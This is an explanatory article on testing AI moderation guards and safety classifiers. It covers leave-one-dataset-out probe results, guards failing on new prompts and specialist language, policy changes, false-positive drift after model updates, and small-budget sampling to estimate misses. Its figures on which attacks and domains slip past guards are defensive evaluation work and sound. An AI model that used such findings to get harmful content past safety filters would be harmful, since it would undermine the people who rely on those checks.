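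The classifiers were linear probes. A language model processes the prompt, and the probe takes the numbers from one of the model's internal layers, multiplies each by a weight fitted in training and adds the results to get a score.

The usual procedure takes both training and test prompts from every dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, the researcher divides all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one, then repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, so the test took 17 rounds.

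With the Llama-3.1-8B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test portions of the same datasets. When Fomin left out whole datasets, it fell to 0.912, which means the share of malicious-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Across four models from three developers, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

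The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. These scores may be on different scales, which could lower the combined figure even if each probe ranked the examples in its own dataset well. But accuracy also fell on all six datasets that had official test portions, four of which are shown here.

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included part of the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
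|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (harmless work emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The Enron row is the most useful to someone building a guard. All of those emails are harmless, so any email flagged is a false positive. The false-positive rate was under 1% when the training data included Enron emails and 17% when it didn't.

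One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier that recognised the layout of an Enron email could label it harmless without learning anything about attacks. The datasets were easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on which layer of the model Fomin used and how Fomin represented that layer's numbers.

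That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a real mixture. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to work only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the AUROC by just 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, didn't close the gap either.

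Results also varied within a single kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but when each in turn was the missing dataset, the probe caught 91% of the requests in AdvBench and only 43% of those in HarmBench. A vendor's score for "harmful requests" may therefore be a poor guide to how the guard will handle harmful requests from another source.

### New prompts and specialist language

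Ready-made guards show similar gaps. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B gave the right verdict on 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The study cautions that this doesn't prove the guard had seen the public prompts in training (contamination). The new prompts were also harder. Most disguised a harmful request as business or research, and only ten were harmless, while the public prompts included hundreds of ordinary conversations.

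Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* by relabelling conversations from nine sources under one set of categories. Three language models labelled each conversation, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The researchers then trained several guards on seven sources and tested them on the other two.

On new conversations from the seven familiar sources, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91.3% for unsafe content and LlamaGuard3-8B had 90.5%. On the two unfamiliar sources, Qwen3Guard had 36.9% and LlamaGuard3 had 66.1%. Unsafe conversations were rarer in the unfamiliar sources, which lowers F1 by itself. But the published scores imply that Qwen3Guard also caught a smaller share of them, at most 36% compared with at least 85% in the familiar sources. Someone choosing between the two guards by their scores on familiar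 sources would have seen almost no difference.

A guard can also fail on technical language. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset because of its risk, so someone who asks how to obscure large haircuts is asking for help with deception. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a test of 2,275 prompts that use technical terms from finance, medicine and law. They collected the terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them, and had three other models label the results. They also trained their own guard, ExpGuard, partly on material made the same way.

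| F1 on prompts | Average of six public test sets | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| Azure | 48.1% | 14.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 93.3% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of specialist knowledge. Different rules are probably part of the cause, because the new test counts fraud and unqualified professional advice as harmful, while general moderation tools mostly look for things like hate, violence and sexual content. WildGuard did just as well on the specialist prompts as on the public ones, so technical language doesn't make every guard fail. ExpGuard's lead comes largely from training on specialist examples. Without them, its score fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's.

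A clinician should look at the results for medicine alone. When WildGuard judged chatbots' answers, its F1 was 82% for finance but 63% for medicine. Some of that difference could come from the labels. People with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the models, but no expert checked the medical or legal ones. A clinician who wrote and labelled even thirty messages would have better evidence about the labels, though far less about the guard's overall error rate.

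### The same item under two rules

The author can test whether a guard follows a revised policy by keeping the content fixed and changing the rule. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their test, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears under several policies. For instance, a medical education site might allow a photograph showing nudity that a strict family site would ban. All but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and violate others.

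The researchers measure this ability with the Policy Shift Score. They take every pair of cases with the same image and type of risk but different correct verdicts, and give credit only if the model gets both right. They calculate the share of correct pairs for each image and type of risk, then average those shares. A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25%, and one that always gave an image the same verdict would score zero.

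| Results from July 2026 | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. A model can raise its F1 by flagging images that look risky, because flagging them is often correct under at least some of the policies. The Policy Shift Score removes that advantage.

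The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on pairs like those in the test. Its F1 was 86.8% under policies similar to its training policies and 67.0% under 12 policies held out of training. A smaller version dropped from 85.6% to 47.8%. Training on varied policies evidently helps, but a model can still make many more mistakes under a new policy.

The task was harder than the forum guard's. Each case combined seven policies, and the model had to find any that the image broke. People who judged a sample without seeing the answers were right 88% to 90% of the time, so most of the images were clear enough to judge. Newer models may do better, and a short text policy should be easier to follow than seven rules about an image.

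In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested rules that contradict common expectations. Their SafeEditBench has about 60 pairs of images. Each pair contains an image that is harmful by ordinary standards and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image, while the strictest bans even a kiss. The share of the same images that count as violations therefore ranges from 0% to 59%, depending on the policy.

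Under the most permissive policy, the right answer was always "safe", but QwenGuard-7B, a guard trained mainly on one fixed policy, got 84% of the images wrong. Llama Guard got every image right under this policy but found none of the violations under three of the other four policies. Someone who tested Llama Guard only under the permissive policy would have seen a perfect score but could not have told whether it was following the policy.

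Piao and colleagues also trained a general-purpose model on labels from one policy at a time. After ordinary training on the permissive policy, the model labeled everything safe, so it scored zero under the others. Ordinary training on the strictest policy raised its F1 under that policy from 70% to 84%, but its accuracy under the permissive one fell from 47% to 41%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts on answers it generates itself, caused less damage but didn't produce a model that worked well under all five policies.

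### Which labels to redo after an edit

People who edit a policy don't have to relabel everything. Song and colleagues stored the facts about each image separately from its label. Three models recorded details such as whether the image showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and the researchers kept the majority answer. A short program then applied each policy to those facts. When the researchers changed a policy, they could rerun the program and see exactly which labels had changed.

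A forum owner can do something similar in a spreadsheet by noting beside each test comment whom it targets, whether it quotes someone else, whether it is friendly teasing, and which rule it breaks, if any. The type of edit then determines which labels could change.

| Edit to the forum's policy | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| Allows something it used to ban, such as insults aimed at public figures | Violations of that rule |
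| Bans something it used to allow, such as mocking a member's spelling | Acceptable comments |
| Changes a definition, so that "insult" covers sarcasm but not mild swearing | Both |
| Makes a rule clearer without changing what it covers | None |

The number of labels the owner has to recheck after editing a rule depends heavily on the edit. In a random sample of 1,000 comments, about ten are violations. Relaxing a rule could change only those ten labels, while adding a ban could change any of the other 990. Notes about each comment can narrow the search. If the edit concerns spelling, for example, the owner can check only the comments whose notes mention it. But notes written before the edit may omit the detail that now matters, and then the owner has to read the comments again.

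Some comments break more than one rule. An insult aimed at a politician may also contain a threat, and the threat still makes the comment a violation after the forum allows such insults. The label "violation" alone doesn't show which rules a comment breaks, so the owner should list them all.

Suppose four of the ten violations in the forum guard's test set insult public figures. The edit makes those four acceptable, so the set now has six violations and fourteen acceptable comments. The owner needs four new violations to get back to ten, but should keep the four relabelled comments. They are now near misses, and they test the edit most directly. The guard should flag them under the old policy and pass them under the new one. If it flags them under both, it hasn't applied the edit. If it passes them under both, its new verdicts are correct but don't show whether it applied the edit.

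The guard still has to recheck all twenty-four comments, including those whose labels couldn't have changed, because a new exception for public figures might also make it allow insults aimed at ordinary members.

### A new model behind an old threshold

Many classifiers produce a score and flag anything at or above a threshold. Suppose a guard flags scores of 80 or more. It scores two violations at 82 and 88, and three acceptable comments at 40, 60 and 75, so every verdict is right. An updated model then adds 10 points to each score. The violations still rank above all the acceptable comments, so the AUROC is still a perfect 1. But the comment that scored 75 now scores 85, and the guard wrongly flags it.

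In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured this effect on real model updates. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or the threshold. They made 18 such comparisons using openly available models.

The worst case was an update from the base version of Mistral-7B to one trained to follow instructions. The probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, so someone who tested it only on violations would have seen an improvement.

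A later Mistral update had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUROC again barely changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973. Forum moderators might welcome having fewer flagged posts to review without realising that the guard now missed most violations.

Across the 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine updates that mostly turned a basic model into an assistant. The other nine updates revised models that were mostly assistants already, which is closer to what happens when a vendor updates a product. In this group, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two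 groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference. A check based on AUROC flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

The operator can easily measure the false-positive rate again by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting the flags. This needs no new labels, because the operator already knows that the prompts are harmless. If the rate has changed, the operator can move the threshold until the guard flags 1% of the prompts again. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts for each of the first nine comparisons, and the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was between 0.98% and 1.02%.

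The new threshold doesn't restore recall. In the worst case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the correction, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When the researchers put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A forum that fills its store of acceptable comments automatically, for instance with every comment that nobody reported, could include harmful ones by accident.

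The forum guard's ten acceptable test comments are too few for this check. If the guard's false-positive rate doubled from 5% to 10%, there would still be a 35% chance that it flagged none of them. With 200 stored comments, the expected number of flags would rise from about 10 to about 20, which the owner could easily notice.

### Guards that only read a policy

Most of these figures come from classifiers trained on labelled examples. A guard that works from a written policy isn't trained on the policy author's labels, so it can't learn from them that everything laid out like an Enron email is harmless. The policy also holds far less information about particular comments than fitted weights can. An 8-point drop in a probe's AUROC therefore doesn't predict how this kind of guard will perform.

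But a policy's author usually adjusts its wording until the guard does well on a set of examples, and wording can matter a great deal. Fomin also had Llama-3.1-8B judge prompts without a probe, and compared four versions of its instructions on about 10,000 prompts.

| Instructions to the model | Hidden attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
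| Names the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

An author who tested only attacks would choose the last version. Its false-positive rate also varied widely with the source of the harmless content: it flagged 41% of one collection of ordinary instructions and 91% of a set of harmless emails. Someone whose acceptable examples included no emails could choose this wording without discovering its worst fault. Although no training was involved, the result would depend on the author's choice of examples, much as a trained classifier's would.

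Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and some guards are much less sensitive to their instructions. Young tried seven prompt formats and found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by 21. Young suggests that this stability may be a sign that a guard will cope with new content. But Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five guards compared and also had the largest drop on new prompts, so trying several wordings of the instructions on the same comments can't replace trying new comments.

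A policy's author can adapt leave-one-dataset-out testing by dividing examples by source. On a forum with boards for news, sport and hobbies, the author could write and revise the policy using only comments from news and sport, then test it on comments from the hobby board. If the guard does much worse there, the wording probably depends on features of the first two boards. Fomin could repeat the procedure 17 times because each new probe started from scratch, but an author can't forget the hobby board's comments after reading them, so each board gives only one clean test.

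The evidence on changing policies applies more directly, because PolicyShiftBench and SafeEditBench gave each model the policy in writing. The main uncertainty is how far results on images carry over to text.

Replacing the model creates a different problem for a guard that returns only "flag" or "allow". The guard shows no threshold, but the new model may still flag milder comments than the old one did, or only harsher ones. Shire and Kim's repair won't work unless the vendor exposes a score or a sensitivity setting. Otherwise, the author has to reword the policy or keep the old model for as long as the vendor offers it. If both models are available for a while, the author can run the stored comments through each and read only those on which the verdicts differ.

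## Checking a guard on real traffic with a small labelling budget

Comparing an old and a new model on stored comments shows where they disagree. The author has to label some current comments to learn how often either model is wrong about what members are writing now. A few hours of labelling can be enough to measure false alarms quite well, but measuring missed violations takes far more work.

### Running the guard without letting it block

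The author first needs the guard's verdicts on real content. One way to collect them is shadow mode, in which the guard runs without blocking anything. AWS offers this as detect mode, and also has a log-only setting that lets a new guardrail run silently while the existing ones keep enforcing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a company's gateway to several vendors' models, makes shadow mode the normal first step for new controls.

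Checking a guard on real traffic can reveal a problem on the first day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that watches an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. One of its rules looked for repeated boilerplate, and on its first shadow run it flagged star ratings that about ten content sources legitimately repeated. The false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the program then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm.

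When a guard flags nothing, that is good evidence that it raises few false alarms but weak evidence that it misses little. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge found no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23.

A guard in shadow mode doesn't remove violations, so a forum should keep its existing moderation running during the test. Shadow mode also can't show how people will respond to being blocked, such as by rewording their comments, because the guard isn't blocking anyone yet.

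### Sampling flagged and unflagged comments separately

Suppose the forum guard runs in shadow mode for a day. It flags 2,925 of the 50,000 comments and passes 47,075. The author has time to label 400. A random sample of all the comments would include only about 23 flagged ones, too few to measure precision, so drawing 200 from each group is better.

The draw has to be random. The author can export the comments to a spreadsheet, give each a random number, sort by that number and take the first 200. Taking the first 200 of the morning would overrepresent people who post early. Shuffling the two samples together and hiding the verdicts also helps. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the automated judge's verdict, which biases labellers towards agreeing with it.

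The author would expect to find about 31 violations among the 200 flagged comments, which gives a precision of about 15%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. The same sample gives a false-positive rate close to 5% (roughly 4.6% to 5.3%), because between 79% and 89% of the 2,925 flags are false and nearly all of the forum's 50,000 comments are acceptable. Ten hand-picked acceptable comments gave a much wider interval of 2% to 40%.

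The unflagged sample is much less informative. Only 50 of the 47,075 unflagged comments are violations, so there is an 81% chance that the author finds none in a sample of 200. If that happens, by the same bound as for any run of clean results, up to 1.5% of the unflagged comments, or about 700, could still be violations. The guard catches about 450 violations, so its recall could be as low as 450 ÷ (450 + 700), or 39%.

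Finding a miss doesn't help much either. From one miss in a sample of 200, you would estimate about 235 misses on the whole forum and a recall of 66%, when the true recall is 90%.

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find relevant documents. They sample the unreviewed documents to estimate "elusion", the share of them that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. On the forum, 2% of the unflagged comments is more than 900 comments, though the margin is much narrower when misses are rare. If the author read 2,399 unflagged comments and found two misses, the recall would probably be between 76% and 98%. Reading that many would take 24 hours at 100 comments an hour, compared with two hours for a useful estimate of precision.

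Random samples can mislead an author who keeps revising the policy until one comes back clean. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that stopping at that point makes the result too optimistic. Even if the revisions changed nothing, a guard that missed 300 violations a day would have a 62% chance of at least one clean result in three samples of 200.

### Looking harder at suspicious comments

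The author can find more misses by sampling suspicious unflagged comments more heavily, for instance those on which the guard was least confident. The raw count then overstates how common misses are, so each miss has to be weighted by how likely the author was to select it:

estimated misses = the sum of 1/π over every miss found

Here π is the probability that the comment entered the sample. A miss that had a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten misses.

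Suppose the author ranks the 47,075 unflagged comments by confidence and separates out the 2,000 most suspicious, which contain 40 of the 50 misses. The author labels 200 of those 2,000 and 200 of the other 45,075.

| Group | Comments | Labelled | Weight of each miss | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| The rest | 45,075 | 200 | 225 | 0 | 0 |

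The estimate is 40 misses, which is close to the truth. A single miss in the second group would have raised it to 265. The weighted estimate is correct on average over many such samples, with a typical error of about 51 misses, compared with about 76 for 400 unflagged comments drawn uniformly.

The gain is modest and depends on the ranking. If the suspicious group had held only 20 of the 50 misses, the typical error would have been 83, worse than with uniform sampling. The worst case also hardly improves, because even if a sample of 200 comments from the second group contains no misses, that group could still contain about 670.

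*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to violating content. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Every item keeps at least a small chance, because no weighting can correct for content that could never be sampled. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

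Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting it by the score's fourth power produced an interval nearly three times as wide as the narrowed one, because the few violations with low scores then carried very large weights in the estimate.

A forum owner should worry most about such low-scoring violations. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several sampling methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The starting model put the probability of fraud below 1% for 39 of those 223. With about 3,560 labels, the 95% intervals from three methods that favoured uncertain transactions contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues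 suspect that when a sample missed the frauds the model had confidently scored as legitimate, the estimate was too low and its interval too narrow. Misses on the forum are even rarer than those frauds, and the owner has only 200 labels.

Dividing the comments into groups first can make the method more reliable. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) sampled from each group in proportion to its size and favoured suspicious items within it. On breast cancer data, favouring suspicious items alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but combining it with grouping was 1.65 times as efficient. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the combined method was about nine times as efficient. It wasn't always the best method, and in some tests grouping made the results worse.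 A forum owner could use the boards as groups, which would at least stop one busy board from filling the sample.

### Using a second guard

Testers can use a second guard to estimate the first one's misses through capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the version for two factory inspectors, which needs to know how many defects each inspector found that the other missed, and how many both found.

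Suppose a second guard catches 400 of the forum's 500 violations, and the first guard catches 360 of those 400. If the two guards' mistakes are unrelated, the second guard's catches are a fair sample of all violations, so the first guard's recall is 360 ÷ 400, or 90%.

Two language models are likely to miss some of the same veiled insults, though, and these shared misses make the estimated recall too high. If the first guard had caught 380 of the second guard's 400, the formula would give a recall of 95% and about 24 misses instead of 50.

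The author also has to count confirmed violations rather than flags. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) applied the classic formula to breast cancer recurrences and found signs that it overestimated their number, because one source included false positives. The paper's remedy was to make the other source a random sample, which requires much of the labelling that the author hoped to avoid.

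Even when the estimate is unreliable, a second guard is a good way to find misses to learn from. If it has the same false-positive rate as the first guard, and its false alarms are unrelated to the first guard's, it will flag about 2,400 comments that the first guard passed, including 40 violations. Labelling 200 of these would find about three misses, whereas a random sample of 200 unflagged comments would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing any.

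### Reports and appeals

Members also find mistakes without being asked. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) identifies user reports and a rule-based filter as the two main mechanisms that bring content to Reddit moderators' attention. If members report 20 violations that the forum guard passed, the guard missed at least 20, so its recall is at most about 96%.

User reports can't show how many more violations the guard missed. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms and may not report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to violating content. A rise in reports might come from more violations or from one annoyed member filing many reports.

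Appeals reveal false alarms only after the guard has started removing comments. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) points out that people whose posts moderators remove unfairly may leave the community, so appeals also undercount false alarms. A random sample of flags gives a better count. Appeals are more useful for explaining why a comment was acceptable, for instance when an apparent insult was an old joke between friends.

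### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

A language model could label all 47,075 unflagged comments in the time a person needs for a few hundred, but it would make mistakes. If the author knows its error rates, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust the total:

true share = (share the model marks − f) ÷ (r − f)

In this formula, r is the model's recall and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose the model catches 80% of the forum guard's 50 misses and wrongly marks 0.5% of the acceptable comments. It then marks about 275 comments, or 0.584% of those it checks. The corrected rate is (0.584% − 0.5%) ÷ (80% − 0.5%), or 0.106%, which matches the actual 50 misses.

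But if the author's estimate of f were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate would be negative, and distinguishing those two values of f would take tens of thousands of human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports the same problem in real data. Where part of the correction relied on only three human labels, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Dobi and colleagues therefore design their labelling prompts mainly to keep false positives low.

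Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't need r or f. A person labels a random subset of the comments that the model has labelled. The author works out how much the model overstates the share of violations in that subset, and subtracts this from the model's estimate of the share across all the comments. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result is correct on average and, in large samples, more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

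It still can't make up for a small sample of unflagged comments. If the author's 200 contained no misses, the estimate would depend on how many of the model's false alarms happened to be among them. It would be 275 misses with none, 40 with one, and −196 with two.

The same method works much better on the flagged comments, where violations are common. Suppose the model labels all 2,925 of them, correctly identifying 85% of the true violations and wrongly marking 5% of the rest as violations. Adding these labels to 200 human labels reduces the margin of error on precision from 5 percentage points to about 3.5, roughly what 400 human labels alone would give.

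A refined version of this method uses the human labels to decide how far to trust the model. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak model and few human labels, this version can be less accurate than the human labels alone, because there are too few of them to judge the model's quality. For data that follow a bell curve, it is more accurate only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 20 human labels, that is about 0.24. The threshold is different for yes-or-no labels.

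The human labels also have to come from the same kind of content as the judge's labels that the author wants to correct. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so error rates measured on one AI agent's records don't necessarily apply to another's. Rates measured on flagged comments may likewise be wrong for unflagged ones.

The author could skip the correction and just read the 275 comments that the model marked. That would take about three hours and find 40 real misses. Those misses would prove that the guard's recall is no higher than 92% and give the author examples to learn from.

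### Ten YouTube creators correct their filters

People who already read their comments can check a guard as they read. *Promptimizer*, a method for doing this by Wang and colleagues, divides a policy into a description, rules for what to catch and rules for what to leave alone. The software classifies each comment five times and shows the user those with inconsistent results to label. Later, the user picks a mistake to fix or reviews a group of similar mistakes, and the software generates suggested edits to the policy.

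The researchers first compared Promptimizer with a fully automatic method in an experiment with 16 students. Each student labelled 200 comments, 100 of them for the final test. All 16 preferred Promptimizer for revising filters, and they rated its revisions more effective. But the two methods did about equally well on the test comments. Fixing the mistakes that bothered people most may have felt like a bigger improvement than it was. The exact scores are doubtful, because the published average F1 is higher than both the average precision and the average recall, which is impossible.

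Wang and colleagues then built the method into a tool called Puffin and gave it to ten YouTube creators, whose subscriber counts ranged from under 500 to over a million. Over three weeks, the creators made 41 filters. Twenty-three were for moderation, such as catching spam or personal attacks, and 18 were for finding welcome comments, such as video ideas. Each week, the researchers asked them to create at least one filter, review the caught comments every other day and revise their filters at least three times. Puffin could hold or delete the comments a filter caught, or take no action, which amounts to shadow mode.

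Reviewing caught comments is a good way to find false alarms. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught comments in which two viewers insulted each other, but she wanted to catch only attacks on herself. Other creators found that their filters lacked necessary information. A filter for irrelevant comments largely failed because it had no information about the video's topic. An author who tests isolated comments in a test box might never notice that the guard needs the rest of the thread.

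This routine is much less likely to reveal misses. Puffin also let creators open the uncaught comments, but their regular task covered only the caught ones. A creator with few comments may read them all and notice what the filter missed, but one with thousands will mostly see misses by chance and will probably notice an open insult sooner than a coded one.

Puffin counts the false positives, false negatives and correct verdicts among the comments a creator has marked. Those counts aren't error rates for the whole channel, because the creator chose which comments to mark. The researchers didn't measure accuracy in the field. The creators were satisfied with Puffin, and six wanted to keep using it, which is evidence that the tool was useful but not that its filters caught most of the comments they should have.

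### Obstacles to sampling real content

A new forum or chatbot has no traffic to sample. *Case as Judge* starts its moderation system with cases that 20 senior moderators labelled over five rounds, then adds real cases from the logs. Moderators check a sample of each new batch and admit the batch if at least 95% of the labels are right. An author working alone can also start with invented cases and replace them with real ones after launch. But a 95% threshold is too loose for an ordinary stream of comments, because nearly all of them are acceptable and a batch could pass even if every violation in it were labelled acceptable.

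Privacy is a bigger problem for private messages than for public comments. To measure how much a guard misses on a clinician's chatbot, somebody has to read conversations that were never flagged as suspicious. Pinterest's system gives its labellers content without user identities, restricts access and limits how long it keeps the samples. A small operator can do the same and tell users that staff may read a sample. But removing names isn't always enough, because a patient's description of an unusual illness may identify them.

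Labelling also takes time and, with some tools, costs money. The 400 comments in the forum example would take one person about four hours to label. Puffin used a commercial model, which cost about $20 to $30 per creator per week, so the researchers loaded only the latest 1,000 comments when a creator joined. Creators with more than 10,000 comments found this limiting.

Some of the comments are unpleasant to read. About 31 of the forum's 200 flagged comments would be violations, and probably none of the 200 unflagged ones. Sampling suspicious comments more heavily reduces the number of labels needed, because more of the comments the labeller reads are abusive. Pinterest uses a model for most of the labelling and leaves human review to trained professionals with support. Volunteers can at least work in short sessions and split the flagged sample. Puffin groups similar mistakes, so users don't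 have to go through distressing comments one by one.

### A test plan

No single set of examples can serve every purpose, so the author should keep several and use each for one job.

| Test set | What goes in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Probing cases | Invented violations, near misses and rewordings, some suggested by a model | Find faults before launch |
| Regression set | Core cases and past failures, with up-to-date labels | Check every policy edit and model update |
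| Held-out set | Labelled comments that the author doesn't look at while revising | Choose between finished versions of the policy |
| Random flagged comments | About 200 from a week in shadow mode | Measure precision and decide whether the guard can act alone |
| Random unflagged comments | At least 200 from the same week | Set an upper limit on misses |
| Suspicious unflagged comments | Low-confidence verdicts, a second guard's flags and members' reports | Find new kinds of violation |

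The author should begin with the probing cases and fix the problems they reveal, then run the guard in shadow mode for a week. If precision is 15%, the guard should send flagged comments to a person rather than delete them. Mistakes found in the samples can go into the regression set. The author should draw new random samples after revising the policy, and again every few months or whenever the forum or the model changes.
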